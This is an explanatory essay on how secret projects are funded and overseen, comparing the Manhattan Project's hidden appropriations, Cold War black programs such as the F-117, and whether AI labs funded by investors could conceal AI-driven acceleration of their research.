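# Secrecy under appropriated and investor funding: the Manhattan Project, black programs and AI labs

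## What can be hidden, and from whom

The United States government has paid for several very large projects in secret. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War with money that Congress provided without an open vote. In the 1980s the Air Force flew the F-117 stealth fighter, which the Pentagon did not acknowledge until November 1988. Defense analysts call a government program "black" when its existence, purpose or cost stays out of the public budget.

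AI labs, the companies (or divisions of companies) that train the most capable AI models, are deploying more capital, as a share of US national output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But the labs' money comes mostly from investors, lenders and customers, who can take it elsewhere. Labs have also begun to hand part of their research to their own AI systems. A lab whose research sped up as a result might prefer to keep quiet about it, but whether it could may depend on who is paying and what they expect to see.

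### Four things to hide, four parties to hide them from

A project can hide any of its existence, purpose, cost and rate of progress from its funder, the public, the legislature as a whole, or rivals (foreign governments for a weapon, competitors for a company). The funder and the legislature are listed separately even when the money is public because, in a black program, a few members of Congress learn the details and the others vote without knowing them.

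Suppose a navy is developing a device that finds submarines from the air. The published budget has a line reading "Project Heron, $400 million" and nothing more. A handful of committee leaders know what Heron is, and every February an admiral tells them how it is going. In March the engineers solve a problem that had held them up for years, and the device starts to improve three times as fast. In April, Heron's secrets stand like this:

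| | Funder (committee leaders) | Public | Rest of the legislature | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | open | open | open | open |
| Purpose | open | secret | secret | partly open, to anyone watching the test flights |
| Cost | open | open | open | open |
| Rate of progress | secret until next February | secret | secret | secret |

The public can therefore learn Heron's cost but not its purpose, and for ten months even the people who pay for it are wrong about its progress. A foreign navy with a good view of the test range may know more about Heron than most legislators who voted for it.

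Disclosing one row of the table can also reveal part of another. Maroni's briefing for Congress, *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (1989), reports the Pentagon's argument that budget totals alone could show an adversary which fields the United States had chosen to concentrate on (her examples are sonar and lasers) and whether it had made a breakthrough. On that view, publishing the cost reveals some of the progress.

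An AI lab's position is nearly the reverse of a black program's. People know that the lab exists and what it is trying to build, and its costs are increasingly public. It can most plausibly hide its rate of progress.

### How Congress provides money

Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation (Congressional Research Service, *The Appropriations Process*). An appropriation is a law that allows the government to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2006) describes a formal procedure with two steps. Congress first passes an authorization, which creates or continues an agency or program and permits later funding for it. It then passes the appropriation that supplies the money.

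The two-step order comes from House and Senate rules, so Congress can fund something it never authorized. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes the Government Accountability Office's statement that such an appropriation "carries its own authorization". The House and Senate Appropriations Committees handle the annual appropriations bills. Congress can also pass a supplemental appropriation during the year for urgent needs such as military operations.

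A secret program can get through this public process because a law can state its purpose broadly while the detail sits in accompanying documents, which can be secret. Special access programs are the formal US category for programs with tighter secrecy rules than ordinary classification. According to Maroni, the chairman and the senior minority member of each of four defense committees could see all the details of these programs, a total of eight people out of the 535 voting members of Congress. Other members of those committees attended hearings. Members outside the committees had to apply through a committee chairman, and the Defense Department made the final decision.

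### How an AI lab raises it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient case because it disclosed its finances in October 2026 and sold shares to the public the following month. It has used four sources of money, and each kind of funder sees different information about the company.

In a private round, a lab sells shares, or debt that later converts into shares, to investors it chooses. Anthropic (2026) lists a May 2026 round that raised $65 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June. Investors can ask to see whatever they like before they commit, and the lab can ask them to keep what they see confidential.

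Deals with cloud companies are more complicated. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google put billions of dollars into Anthropic as convertible debt. Anthropic could in turn pay a total of $807 billion under contracts for computing and other infrastructure, including one with Amazon for $110 billion, according to the same article. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Heron's committee leaders were not also its competitors. A lab that shows its backers how fast it is moving may be showing its competitors, and this raises its disclosure cost, meaning what a company loses by revealing something, chiefly to rivals and regulators.

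Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from sales in the first half of 2026. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. As funders, customers are demanding, but they test the product on sale, which tells them little about how soon the next one is coming.

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a prospectus, also called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and then pitches the shares to investors at meetings called a roadshow. Anthropic's listing raised about $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company. Once anyone can buy a share, the funder and the public are hard to tell apart, and a rival's analysts can read the prospectus too.

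A lab that is a division of a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, can skip much of this. Its parent funds it, and the parent's executives can hear about its progress without a filing.

### Acceleration

Acceleration here means that a lab's research progresses faster because AI does part of it. Anthropic claimed early signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself" in a research agenda that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. Axios calls this recursive self-improvement, but Fortune (2026) defines that term more narrowly, as AI systems that design, build and train their own successors autonomously. Acceleration also includes the case where people make every decision in a lab and AI gets them to the next result somewhat sooner.

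*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the amount of work AI does from the speed of progress that results. One of its measures of speed is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed test score. If a lab needed 100 units of computation for some score two years ago, 50 last year and 25 now, it has doubled its efficiency each year, so its progress is fast but not accelerating. If the latest figure were 12.5, the lab would have doubled its efficiency twice in the past year, and its speed would have risen from one doubling a year to two.

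Even then AI may not be the cause. The lab might have hired more researchers or bought more chips for experiments. What one wants is a ratio:

acceleration = actual speed ÷ speed the same lab would have reached without AI's help

If the lab would have managed 1.6 doublings with the same people and chips but no AI, then AI made its research 1.25 times as fast. The lab can't observe the 1.6 and has to estimate it, though from far better data than an outsider has. A lab can therefore withhold the figures from which others would infer its acceleration without being sure of the answer itself.

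The figures that do become public often measure the wrong thing. Fortune reports Anthropic's statements that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Both figures describe code output rather than the speed of research. Research could speed up only modestly despite the eightfold increase if the experiments that use the code must wait for chips, and Chan, Winter and colleagues list limited computing power among the things that could hold acceleration back.

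A bomb factory covers land and draws in workers, and an aircraft eventually has to fly, so someone with a camera can count buildings or planes. But a lab that has doubled its research speed may look the same as before, with the same offices and data centers. Outsiders mostly see released models, which lag behind the research. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4. Anyone judging the company by its products during those months was relying on outdated evidence. Labs use new systems internally first, and Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes how little outsiders know about systems that stay inside companies,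 though it acknowledges that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues think outsiders could use public sources to estimate how many researchers a lab employs and how it divides its computing power between activities. A shift of computing power toward running AI systems internally would be a clue to how much work AI does, but outsiders would still have to guess how fast the research is going.

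### The claim, and where it is weak

The claim tested here is that an AI lab could not hide acceleration for long. The argument is that a lab must repeatedly persuade investors who can refuse, so they want evidence. Acceleration would be very persuasive evidence, since it promises better models sooner than the competition's. Once a lab has shown it to enough investors, the public and its rivals know as well. Officials running a secret weapons program face no such pressure to disclose, because they can brief a few legislators behind closed doors and the rest will vote for the money.

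Anthropic's listing gives the claim some support. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that relying on its own models to build later ones could pass on flaws, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. But the warning gives no figure for the speed.

Of the 20 AI researchers in the interview study who gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Participants said labs might be pushed toward openness by the need to make money from the models, by insiders leaking milestones and by a culture of boasting. Of these pressures, only the need for money has much to do with funders. Some participants thought a lab might sell a weaker version and keep the full one for itself, which would satisfy customers while telling them very little. These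 are the expectations of a small group, and nobody has yet been able to check them against what labs do.

The claim's treatment of investors is its more obvious weakness, because a company can persuade them in private too. Even Anthropic's share listing began in private, when Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially on June 1. The public version came out in late October. Alongside the listing, the company sold about $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The secrecy was imperfect, since Reuters reporters had read a copy of the prospectus about four weeks before publication, according to their story in Business Standard, *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Still, a lab with a few rich and discreet backers could be closer to the Pentagon's position than the claim implies.

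The claim also understates how much proof legislators want. In the late 1980s, members of Congress who had access to secret briefings still pushed for public cost figures. Maroni describes a defense act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989 that required the Pentagon to report every special access program to the leaders of the four defense committees, and to file regular cost reports on three of the programs, including the B-2 stealth bomber. The act also expressed Congress's view that publishing the three programs' total costs would not harm national security. Under this pressure, the Air Force released an estimate of $516 million per bomber in December 1988.

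How much proof they got on other programs is harder to tell. Maroni reports that some congressional staff argued that secret programs got a much closer look than the ordinary defense programs the same staff handled, because the few people with clearance gave them so much attention. But the House Armed Services Committee reported that Pentagon investigators had found no record of any inspection for a quarter of contractors' special access operations. A defense official disputed the committee's account of the investigation, and Maroni judged that nobody could use unclassified information to verify claims about how well such programs ran.

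## How the Manhattan Project was paid for without an open vote

The United States government first spent money on what became the atomic bomb in February 1940. The amount was $6,000, small enough to keep quiet without a special arrangement with Congress. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the spending followed a recommendation by an official Uranium Committee to buy graphite and uranium oxide. The money supported Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, physicists at Columbia University who were trying to build a pile, a stack of the two materials in which a nuclear reaction would sustain itself. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" at the time.

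President Franklin Roosevelt discussed larger sums on October 9, 1941, with Vannevar Bush, who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's agency for military science. Roosevelt asked Bush to find out what a bomb would cost, including the factories, and indicated that he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Finding the money became much easier after the United States entered the war two months later.

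### The Engineers' construction funds

In 1942 the Army took over most of the work. Bush arranged for its Corps of Engineers to handle plant design, materials and sites, with $54 million of the budget proposed for 1943. The scientists kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants, as Atomic Archive reports. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, project leaders picked the Army partly because they thought it could enforce secrecy best. The choice also helped with money, because the Corps had its own construction funds and its chief could charge a factory in Tennessee to them like any other building job.

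That December Bush sent the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff a summary of the finances. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) puts the program's total cost at around $400 million. The project had so far received $85 million from the construction funds of the Chief of Engineers. Bush wanted the President to ask Congress for at least the remaining $315 million early in 1943, but he did not want to wait for it. He recommended that the Chief of Engineers be allowed to sign contracts for more money than he had, and to pay the bills from any funds under his control until new money replaced them.

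Under that plan, the Army would promise much of the money to contractors before Congress received the request, so a refusal would have meant not paying for half-built plants.

Bush warned that nobody could yet estimate the total cost even approximately. One reason was that the scientists had raised their estimate of how much explosive material a bomb needed, and more material required larger plants. In June they had thought 5 to 10 kilograms would be enough, but by December they thought an efficient bomb needed about 25.

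The contracts also exposed the government to a cost that no estimate included. Bush recommended that the government protect its contractors against any loss, including claims for deaths, because the work was unusually hazardous. He thought there was a very slight chance that the process for making plutonium, one of the two bomb materials, could destroy all life over a large area. The President, rather than Congress, would authorize this protection.

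### An account called "Expediting Production"

By 1944, according to Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for *The New York Times*, Roosevelt's officials feared that Germany was moving faster and decided that taking money from other budget lines was no longer enough. They asked Congress for about $800 million for the bomb, in a form that most members would not recognize. Edmondson published her reconstruction of these events in January 2024 and described her research that April in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

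Barton Bernstein, an emeritus professor at Stanford who has written on nuclear history, severely criticized her article. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes his complaint that she mostly reported what historians already knew, made a number of errors and left out important context. His criticism is a reason to check her details, but not much of a reason to doubt the outline, since he thinks most of it was already known.

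The best check on Edmondson's account is the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote to Secretary Henry Stimson on February 25. Patterson called it a constant problem to get money from Congress while keeping the project secret. He wrote that the money had come from appropriations to the Corps of Engineers and from "Expediting Production" funds under his own supervision. Edmondson likewise found the $800 million under "Expediting Production" in the Army's spending bill for 1944. The committee report she read explained the item with a paragraph about providing the armed forces with modern equipment. She told Statecraft that she would not have questioned the phrase if she had been covering the bill.

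The title was vague but hardly false, since the project was trying to produce something in a great hurry. Most of its purchases were also of kinds the War Department made everywhere. Atomic Archive compares the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army unit in charge, with any other large construction company, in that it prepared sites, let contracts, hired people, built housing and ordered materials. When members of Congress finally questioned Patterson in person, much of the discussion was about land, housing and roads.

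People who see only the total of a broad account can't pick out a particular sum within it. Suppose an account rises from $3 billion to $3.8 billion in a year when most military accounts are rising. A member reading the bill on the House floor would have no particular reason to question the increase, but a member of the subcommittee that examines the War Department's requests would want to know where the extra $800 million was going.

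Patterson wrote that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" in closed sessions with the House Subcommittee on Military Appropriations, and had explained that it was the reason for the large requests under both headings. He and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, had both testified about it off the record. The broad title was enough for the full House, but the subcommittee also needed an explanation, and it accepted one that left out what the project was.

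Some critics think the arrangement broke the Constitution. The review *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'* puts the cost at about $2 billion, spent without explicit congressional authorization. Wills cites the Constitution's appropriations clause, which requires both an appropriation by Congress and a regular public account of spending. The claim that Congress never appropriated the money is the weaker objection, at least for the 1944 funds, which Congress appropriated in words broad enough to cover the project and which needed no separate authorization. The lack of a public account is harder to defend, because a reader of the published accounts could not have learned that the country was building a bomb.

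### The meetings of 1944

Stimson and Bush asked congressional leaders for the money in person, at separate meetings for the House and the Senate. Edmondson found that Marshall's presence at the House meeting made a great impression. Another commitment kept Marshall from the Senate meeting, and Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later said he had never heard of Bush before they met.

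The officials put as little in writing as they could. One senator got a telephone call an hour beforehand and was told not to tell even his staff where he was going. Senator Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma wrote in a memoir that he had never come across the word "fission" until that day. He was astonished that a single plane could drop such a bomb.

According to Edmondson, Stimson and his colleagues asked the leaders not only for the money but also to hide the sum in the bill and discourage questions about it. She searched the record of the floor debates in both chambers and found that no one asked about the item. One senator objected to a provision that he thought had nothing to do with military spending. In committee, members discussed the training of cadets and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force.

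It is unclear how much the leaders had to discourage questions. According to the National Constitution Center, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disclosed after the war that congressional leaders had helped to get the funds through by telling other members that the spending was part of the war effort and should not be questioned. Edmondson could not tell whether anyone had discouraged questions before the hearings or whether nobody noticed the item. Since the project needed money more than once, leaders may have discouraged questions about some bills while the item went unnoticed in others.

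The secret nearly got out soon after the briefing. Rayburn told a historian that he saw one of the seven briefed members talking to a reporter, and that the man looked guilty when he noticed Rayburn. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet. The story depends on Rayburn's memory, but it fits the period. Edmondson points out that the wartime press was censored much more heavily than today's, and that the reporter would have had only one source for an extraordinary claim.

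The leaders' main evidence was the standing of the people who asked. Legislators who had never heard of fission could not judge whether a bomb was feasible, so they relied on their judgment of Marshall, whom Rayburn greatly admired. Patterson used the same kind of argument when he had to defend the project to three skeptical congressmen in 1945. He told them that Bush and others of the highest qualifications backed it, that the contractors were the most capable industrial companies in the country, and that Groves spent all his time on it. These points did not show whether the work was on schedule.

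In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum of April 23, Groves (1945) gave Stimson a detailed account of problems with one of the two bomb designs. Scientific difficulties had ended hopes of having it ready in late spring, and it would need more material than planned and give a weaker explosion for its weight. In the same memorandum, Groves wrote that the legislators who knew the secret had learned the project's general purposes.

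### How many members knew

According to the opening of the Statecraft interview, officials hid the money from all but eight legislators, though Edmondson herself speaks of "seven or eight". Groves names seven: Senators Barkley, Thomas of Oklahoma, Bridges and White, and from the House Rayburn, Majority Leader McCormack and Minority Leader Martin. Groves wrote that Roosevelt had approved telling them to keep the project secure while Congress considered its appropriations.

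Seven is the better figure for the number of members of Congress whom officials briefed on the project's purpose before the spring of 1945. Groves wrote his list privately to Stimson, who had attended the meetings and would have noticed a missing name. Patterson's memorandum is consistent with the list. He suggested that Stimson consult the Speaker and the leaders, with whom he had "already discussed the matter", and also the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees. The wording implies that the chairmen were not in the original group, although their committees handled the money. An eighth member is still possible, because the organizers invited at least one senator without writing anything down.

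The number depends on what "knew" means, however. The members of the House subcommittees who met in closed session knew that the War Department had a very secret, expensive project that it thought vital to the war, but they did not know its purpose. Many other members had heard rumors. Counting only the seven makes the secret seem better kept than it was, and the partly informed members caused the trouble.

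According to the National Counterintelligence Center, by early 1943 employees of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing information about the project to Communist Party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The arrangements with Congress did nothing to prevent this, since the spies worked in the laboratories. The Soviet Union therefore had technical information about the bomb at a time when the chairman of a Senate committee on war spending could not find out what one of the project's factories was for.

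### The members who asked

That chairman was Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, whose committee was looking for waste and profiteering in war production. He had become suspicious of a plant near Pasco, Washington, which was the Hanford works, where the project made plutonium. In June 1943 Stimson telephoned him and asked him not to pursue it. Edmondson sums up Stimson's message as "Trust us on this one, Harry". Truman had the formal power to investigate, but he agreed on the word of a cabinet secretary in wartime.

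In his memorandum, Patterson reminded Stimson that the Truman committee had once decided to visit Pasco and the War Department had refused. This may be the same episode or a later one. When Truman became vice president in January 1945, he still did not know what Hanford made. He received his briefing after Roosevelt's death in April made him president.

Truman's questions came out of his committee's work, but others reached Congress from voters. The project then employed about 120,000 people, according to Patterson, and the Army had trouble recruiting them. Members heard from constituents about great waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" over the project's size, its cost and members' inability to learn anything official about its nature. Edmondson told Statecraft that Truman and one congressman were the only people she could find who had raised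 an eyebrow, which understates the concern in Congress.

The congressman was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Subcommittee on Military Appropriations who paid his own way to military sites to look for waste. He noticed the project's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army would not let him in. Early in 1944 he insisted on going there to check the stories of waste, but Patterson talked him out of it, "at least for the time being".

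A year later, the Expediting Production account ran short. In February 1945 Patterson went to another House subcommittee, which handled such deficiencies, and asked for permission to move other War Department appropriations into the account. In closed session he explained that the money was for the Manhattan District, that the President had directed the work and that the project had spent $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several further questions, but the subcommittee did not object to the transfer.

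Engel wrote to Stimson, and on February 24 Patterson went to see him with Groves and another colleague. Two members of the deficiencies subcommittee, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, also attended. Patterson first told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. He then said that he did not know the nature of the project, although he supervised part of its money. Groves did know. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was doing with public funds, that he had gone as far as he could, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

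The threat was serious because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report the following Wednesday. Patterson told Stimson that they had to decide by Tuesday night what to offer Engel. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly, had proposed showing him a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Engel indicated that this might be enough, though he was still eager to visit Tennessee.

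Engel's main worry seems to have been waste, and the breakdown addressed it. A funder with that worry can accept knowing little about a project's purpose if the costs look reasonable. Patterson recommended showing Engel the figures, which he expected would again satisfy him "for the time being". He also recommended that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen of outstanding discretion for a general tour of the two main sites.

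A visit did take place. Edmondson believes that Roosevelt approved a trip to Oak Ridge for Engel and a handful of other congressmen, and that Truman, who had failed to get into Hanford as a senator, had to approve it again after Roosevelt died. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson is cautious about Groves's recollections and found no record of what Engel thought.

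The caution has some basis. In his April memorandum Groves assured Stimson that members of Congress who forwarded questions from the public had been "most cooperative" in accepting that security prevented an answer, though two months earlier he had heard Engel threaten an investigation.

### The cost, and what kept the questions off

These are the main figures for the project's money. They come from different moments, and they do not all count the same thing.

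| Date | Sum | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | The first government spending |
| December 1942 | $85 million | Money received so far from the Engineers' construction funds |
| December 1942 | About $400 million | Bush's estimate of the whole program |
| 1944 | About $800 million | The sum placed under Expediting Production |
| February 1945 | $1.2 billion | Spending to date, as Patterson told a House subcommittee |
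| End of the war | About $2.2 billion | Total spending, according to Atomic Archive |

The final cost was more than five times Bush's estimate, so each later request could have started an argument about the overrun if more members of Congress had known about the project's budget.

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If both are right, the project spent a billion dollars in about six months, although Groves reported in April that construction at Hanford was essentially complete. Perhaps Patterson counted only money already paid out and the later total includes commitments. Or perhaps his figure was too low, in which case even the few members who were told a cost in closed session had the wrong one.

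The war was a large part of why officials could deflect questions about the project. Patterson could tell a subcommittee that the project was most important to winning the war, and Rayburn could appeal to a reporter's patriotism. In peacetime, Stimson's call might have made Truman more suspicious. According to Atomic Archive, Groves knew that money would come as long as the White House supported him, and secrecy let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

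The small number of people in control also mattered. Seven leaders could speak for both parties in both chambers, so no organized opposition had a reason to attack the item.

These conditions were temporary, and Patterson's repeated "for the time being" suggests that he knew it. In 1942 Bush had reported only a good chance that bomb production would start before or during the first half of 1945. If the bomb had failed, or the war had ended before it was ready, Engel would presumably have asked again, and officials could no longer have answered that victory depended on silence. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 meant that the War Department never had to explain a secret $2 billion failure to Congress.

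Patterson offered Engel figures and perhaps a tour, but did not mention any promise to account for the rest of the money after the war. Senator Thomas thought Congress would need an explanation. A University of Oklahoma archive summary describes a letter in which he asked Groves for a statement on the bomb's legislative history, partly to explain how the government could have used so large a sum without Congress's knowledge.

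In late 1944 Groves commissioned a history of the whole project, with a chapter on its contacts with legislators and a volume on its fiscal procedures, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified records. The history was classified, and only a handful of copies were made. About a third of its volumes were still wholly or partly secret when the Department of Energy began to put the rest online.

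## How black programs such as the F-117 were carried in the defense budget

During World War II, Stimson and Patterson deflected questions by telephoning senators and appealing to the need to win the war. Cold War officials had to keep secrets for decades, mostly in peacetime, from a Congress whose members kept changing. They came to rely less on personal favors and more on permanent rules, some of which Congress wrote into law.

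### Moving money between agencies

Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947. The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 exempted the agency from publicly disclosing its activities, budget and personnel, according to Teaching American History's *The Central Intelligence Act of 1949* (2023).

The CIA also needed a way to receive money without a published appropriation. Patterson had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move money to the bomb project, but the CIA has standing permission. Under a provision now in the U.S. Code's *General authorities*, other agencies may transfer money to it with the approval of the White House budget office, even if other laws restrict transfers between appropriations. The CIA may then spend the money without following the limits Congress placed on the original appropriation.

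Suppose Congress appropriates $2 billion for Air Force aircraft, and the Air Force transfers $150 million of that to the CIA. The published law still lists $2 billion for aircraft, so a member who voted for it knows the total but is wrong about how $150 million of it is spent.

In the mid-1970s a committee of the 94th U.S. Congress objected that hiding intelligence spending in other accounts made the rest of the budget unreliable. Most members of Congress did not know what the intelligence agencies spent, and they could not be sure that money in the open appropriations went where they had voted to send it. The committee reported that no item in the federal budget was "above suspicion" as a hiding place.

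They also thought the secrecy violated the constitutional requirement of a public account, an objection that critics make to the Manhattan Project as well. William Richardson, an insurance claims adjuster, had already taken that complaint to court twice. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Supreme Court Rejects Taxpayer Challenge to CIA Secrecy* recounts that the Court held, over four dissents, that he lacked standing, the right to sue. The Court therefore did not decide whether the secrecy was constitutional, and the secrecy continued.

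The few legislators who were told about a program could be told late. According to a book review published by the CIA, its director, Allen Dulles, first mentioned the U-2 spy plane to a member of Congress in December 1955, over cocktails at Senator Leverett Saltonstall's townhouse. The program was already a year old. A few weeks later, Dulles briefed the leaders of the subcommittees that handled the CIA and let them decide whom else to tell.

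### Code names, gaps and larger programs

The Defense Department had several ways to hide a weapon in its own budget. One was to print a name without a purpose or amount. *Shadowy Spending* (1985), in the Wall Street Journal, listed budget lines called "Theme Castle", "Omega", "Bernie" and "Leo". Listed this way, Heron, the invented submarine finder, would have kept its line in the budget, but the $400 million would have been left out.

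Officials could also remove a line from the published budget. The Defense Mapping Agency prepared the data that guided bombers and cruise missiles. Its research budget rose from $70 million in 1983 to a requested $207 million for 1985, after which the Pentagon stopped publishing the figure.

A program could also share the budget of a larger one. Maroni reports the department's explanation that some special access programs had no separate funding because the secret part was a feature of a bigger weapon, whose budget paid for it. Heron's $400 million might be included in $5 billion for patrol aircraft. This is probably the hardest method for an outsider to detect, since every line in the published budget has an amount and the amounts add up.

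When the Pentagon withheld the amounts for individual programs, outsiders could still estimate the hidden spending by adding up the published amounts and subtracting the sum from the published total. According to the Wall Street Journal, people who did this with the $302 billion defense plan of 1985 estimated that the Pentagon was hiding between $10 billion and $30 billion. Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, said the Russians could do it with "third-grade mathematics", though the width of the range suggests it was somewhat harder than that.

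Code names could also hint at a program's purpose. David Morrison of the Center for Defense Information, a research group often critical of the government, believed that names beginning with "Seek" meant radar, because unclassified Pentagon documents called a known air defense radar "Seek Igloo".

The committees received the real figures in classified annexes, secret documents that accompany a bill or a committee's report on it. By 1989, according to Maroni, any member of Congress could ask to see the annexes covering the main intelligence agencies. Members' personal staff could not, so members had to interpret the figures without their help.

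### Special access programs

Members of Congress could see less of the Pentagon's secret weapons than of its intelligence agencies. Maroni cites congressional auditors' count of about 200 approvals for special access programs. Under the rules for these programs, rank or title alone did not entitle anyone to access, including members of Congress.

Special access programs fall into three categories, according to how much officials admit and to whom.

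| Category | What officials say publicly | Who in Congress receives the details |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The program exists, but most details are secret (the B-2 bomber in the late 1980s) | The defense committees |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing that confirms the program exists (the F-117 until November 1988) | The defense committees, in closed session |
| Waived | Nothing that confirms the program exists | Only the chairmen and senior minority members of those committees |

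Congress set the reporting rules for special access programs in December 1987, in the defense act that also required cost reports on the B-2. The rules are in section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. By March 1 each year, the secretary of defense must tell the defense committees the total requested for all special access programs. For each program, he must give a brief description, the main milestones, the cost in every past year, and cost estimates for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. By February 1, he must list any new special access programs, justify their status and identify existing programs that resemble them.

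The secretary may not start a program until 30 days after notifying the committees. He must also normally give them 14 days' notice before making a program's secrets public.

Someone who reads these reports for several years could spot a program that keeps missing its milestones. A sudden speed-up would be harder to catch, because a program that accelerates in April need not appear in a report until the following March.

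The secretary may leave information out of a report if he decides, case by case, that including it would harm national security. He must then give the missing information, with his reasons, to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee.

The Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Congress Mistakenly Publishes Intelligence Budget* (1994) counts eight such people. That was correct under the original law, which covered the two Armed Services committees and the two defense appropriations subcommittees. In 1990 Congress added the two full Appropriations committees, raising the number to twelve, or fewer when one person holds two of the posts.

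It is less clear which of these duties still apply. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the requirement for the two annual reports ended on December 31, 2021. Collier (2026) writes in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* that the reporting requirements Congress imposed in the B-2 era are still law. Both could be partly right, because the note does not mention the 30-day wait, the notice before disclosure or the waiver rule.

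In 1989 a few committee staff had clearance for black programs, but Maroni found none who could see all of them. The Defense Department maintained that Congress collectively knew about every program. Even if that was true, a staff member who handled only some of the programs could not compare them with the rest.

Regular reports did not guarantee that senior officials knew how a program was going. The 1987 act required cost reports on three programs, including the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, a Navy attack plane later called the A-12. The government canceled the plane after it had become a multibillion-dollar program. The Secrecy & Government Bulletin cites it in discussing how easily program managers can keep basic information from senior officials in their own agency.

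### The size of the black budget

Maroni wrote in 1989 that no authoritative public total for black spending existed. Press accounts based on the work of two research groups suggested that it had risen from $5.5 billion in fiscal year 1981 to perhaps $24 billion to $35 billion in the fiscal year 1990 request. She warned that these figures overstated spending on secret weapons because they included some intelligence programs.

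The House Armed Services Committee calculated that black funding had grown eightfold between 1981 and 1986. An eightfold rise from $5.5 billion would have reached $44 billion by 1986, more than the highest estimate for 1990, so the committee was probably counting a narrower set of programs with a smaller starting sum. It did not publish the figures behind its calculation. Its chairman, Les Aspin, said that two programs, the stealth bomber and the Advanced Cruise Missile, accounted for a major part of the money. The black budget could therefore have grown quickly without a large rise in the number of secret programs, because a weapon costs far more to produce than to design.

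The government now publishes its total spending on intelligence, which only partly overlaps with the black budget. That total includes much that is not a black program, and it omits secret weapons unrelated to intelligence.

For most of the Cold War and some time after it, intelligence spending was included in the defense budget but "not identified", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*. In 1994 Congress voted to keep the total secret, but a House subcommittee then published much of the intelligence budget by mistake, including a $3.1 billion request for the CIA, as the Secrecy & Government Bulletin reported. The CIA first released an official total in 1997, in response to a lawsuit. It was $26.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Releases Long-Secret Yearly Espionage Budget* (1997).

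In 2007, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, Congress required disclosure of the total for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and the other national agencies. The Pentagon also publishes a total for its Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, although, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, no statute requires it to. The table gives the totals in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

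| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 63.5 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027 (requested) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

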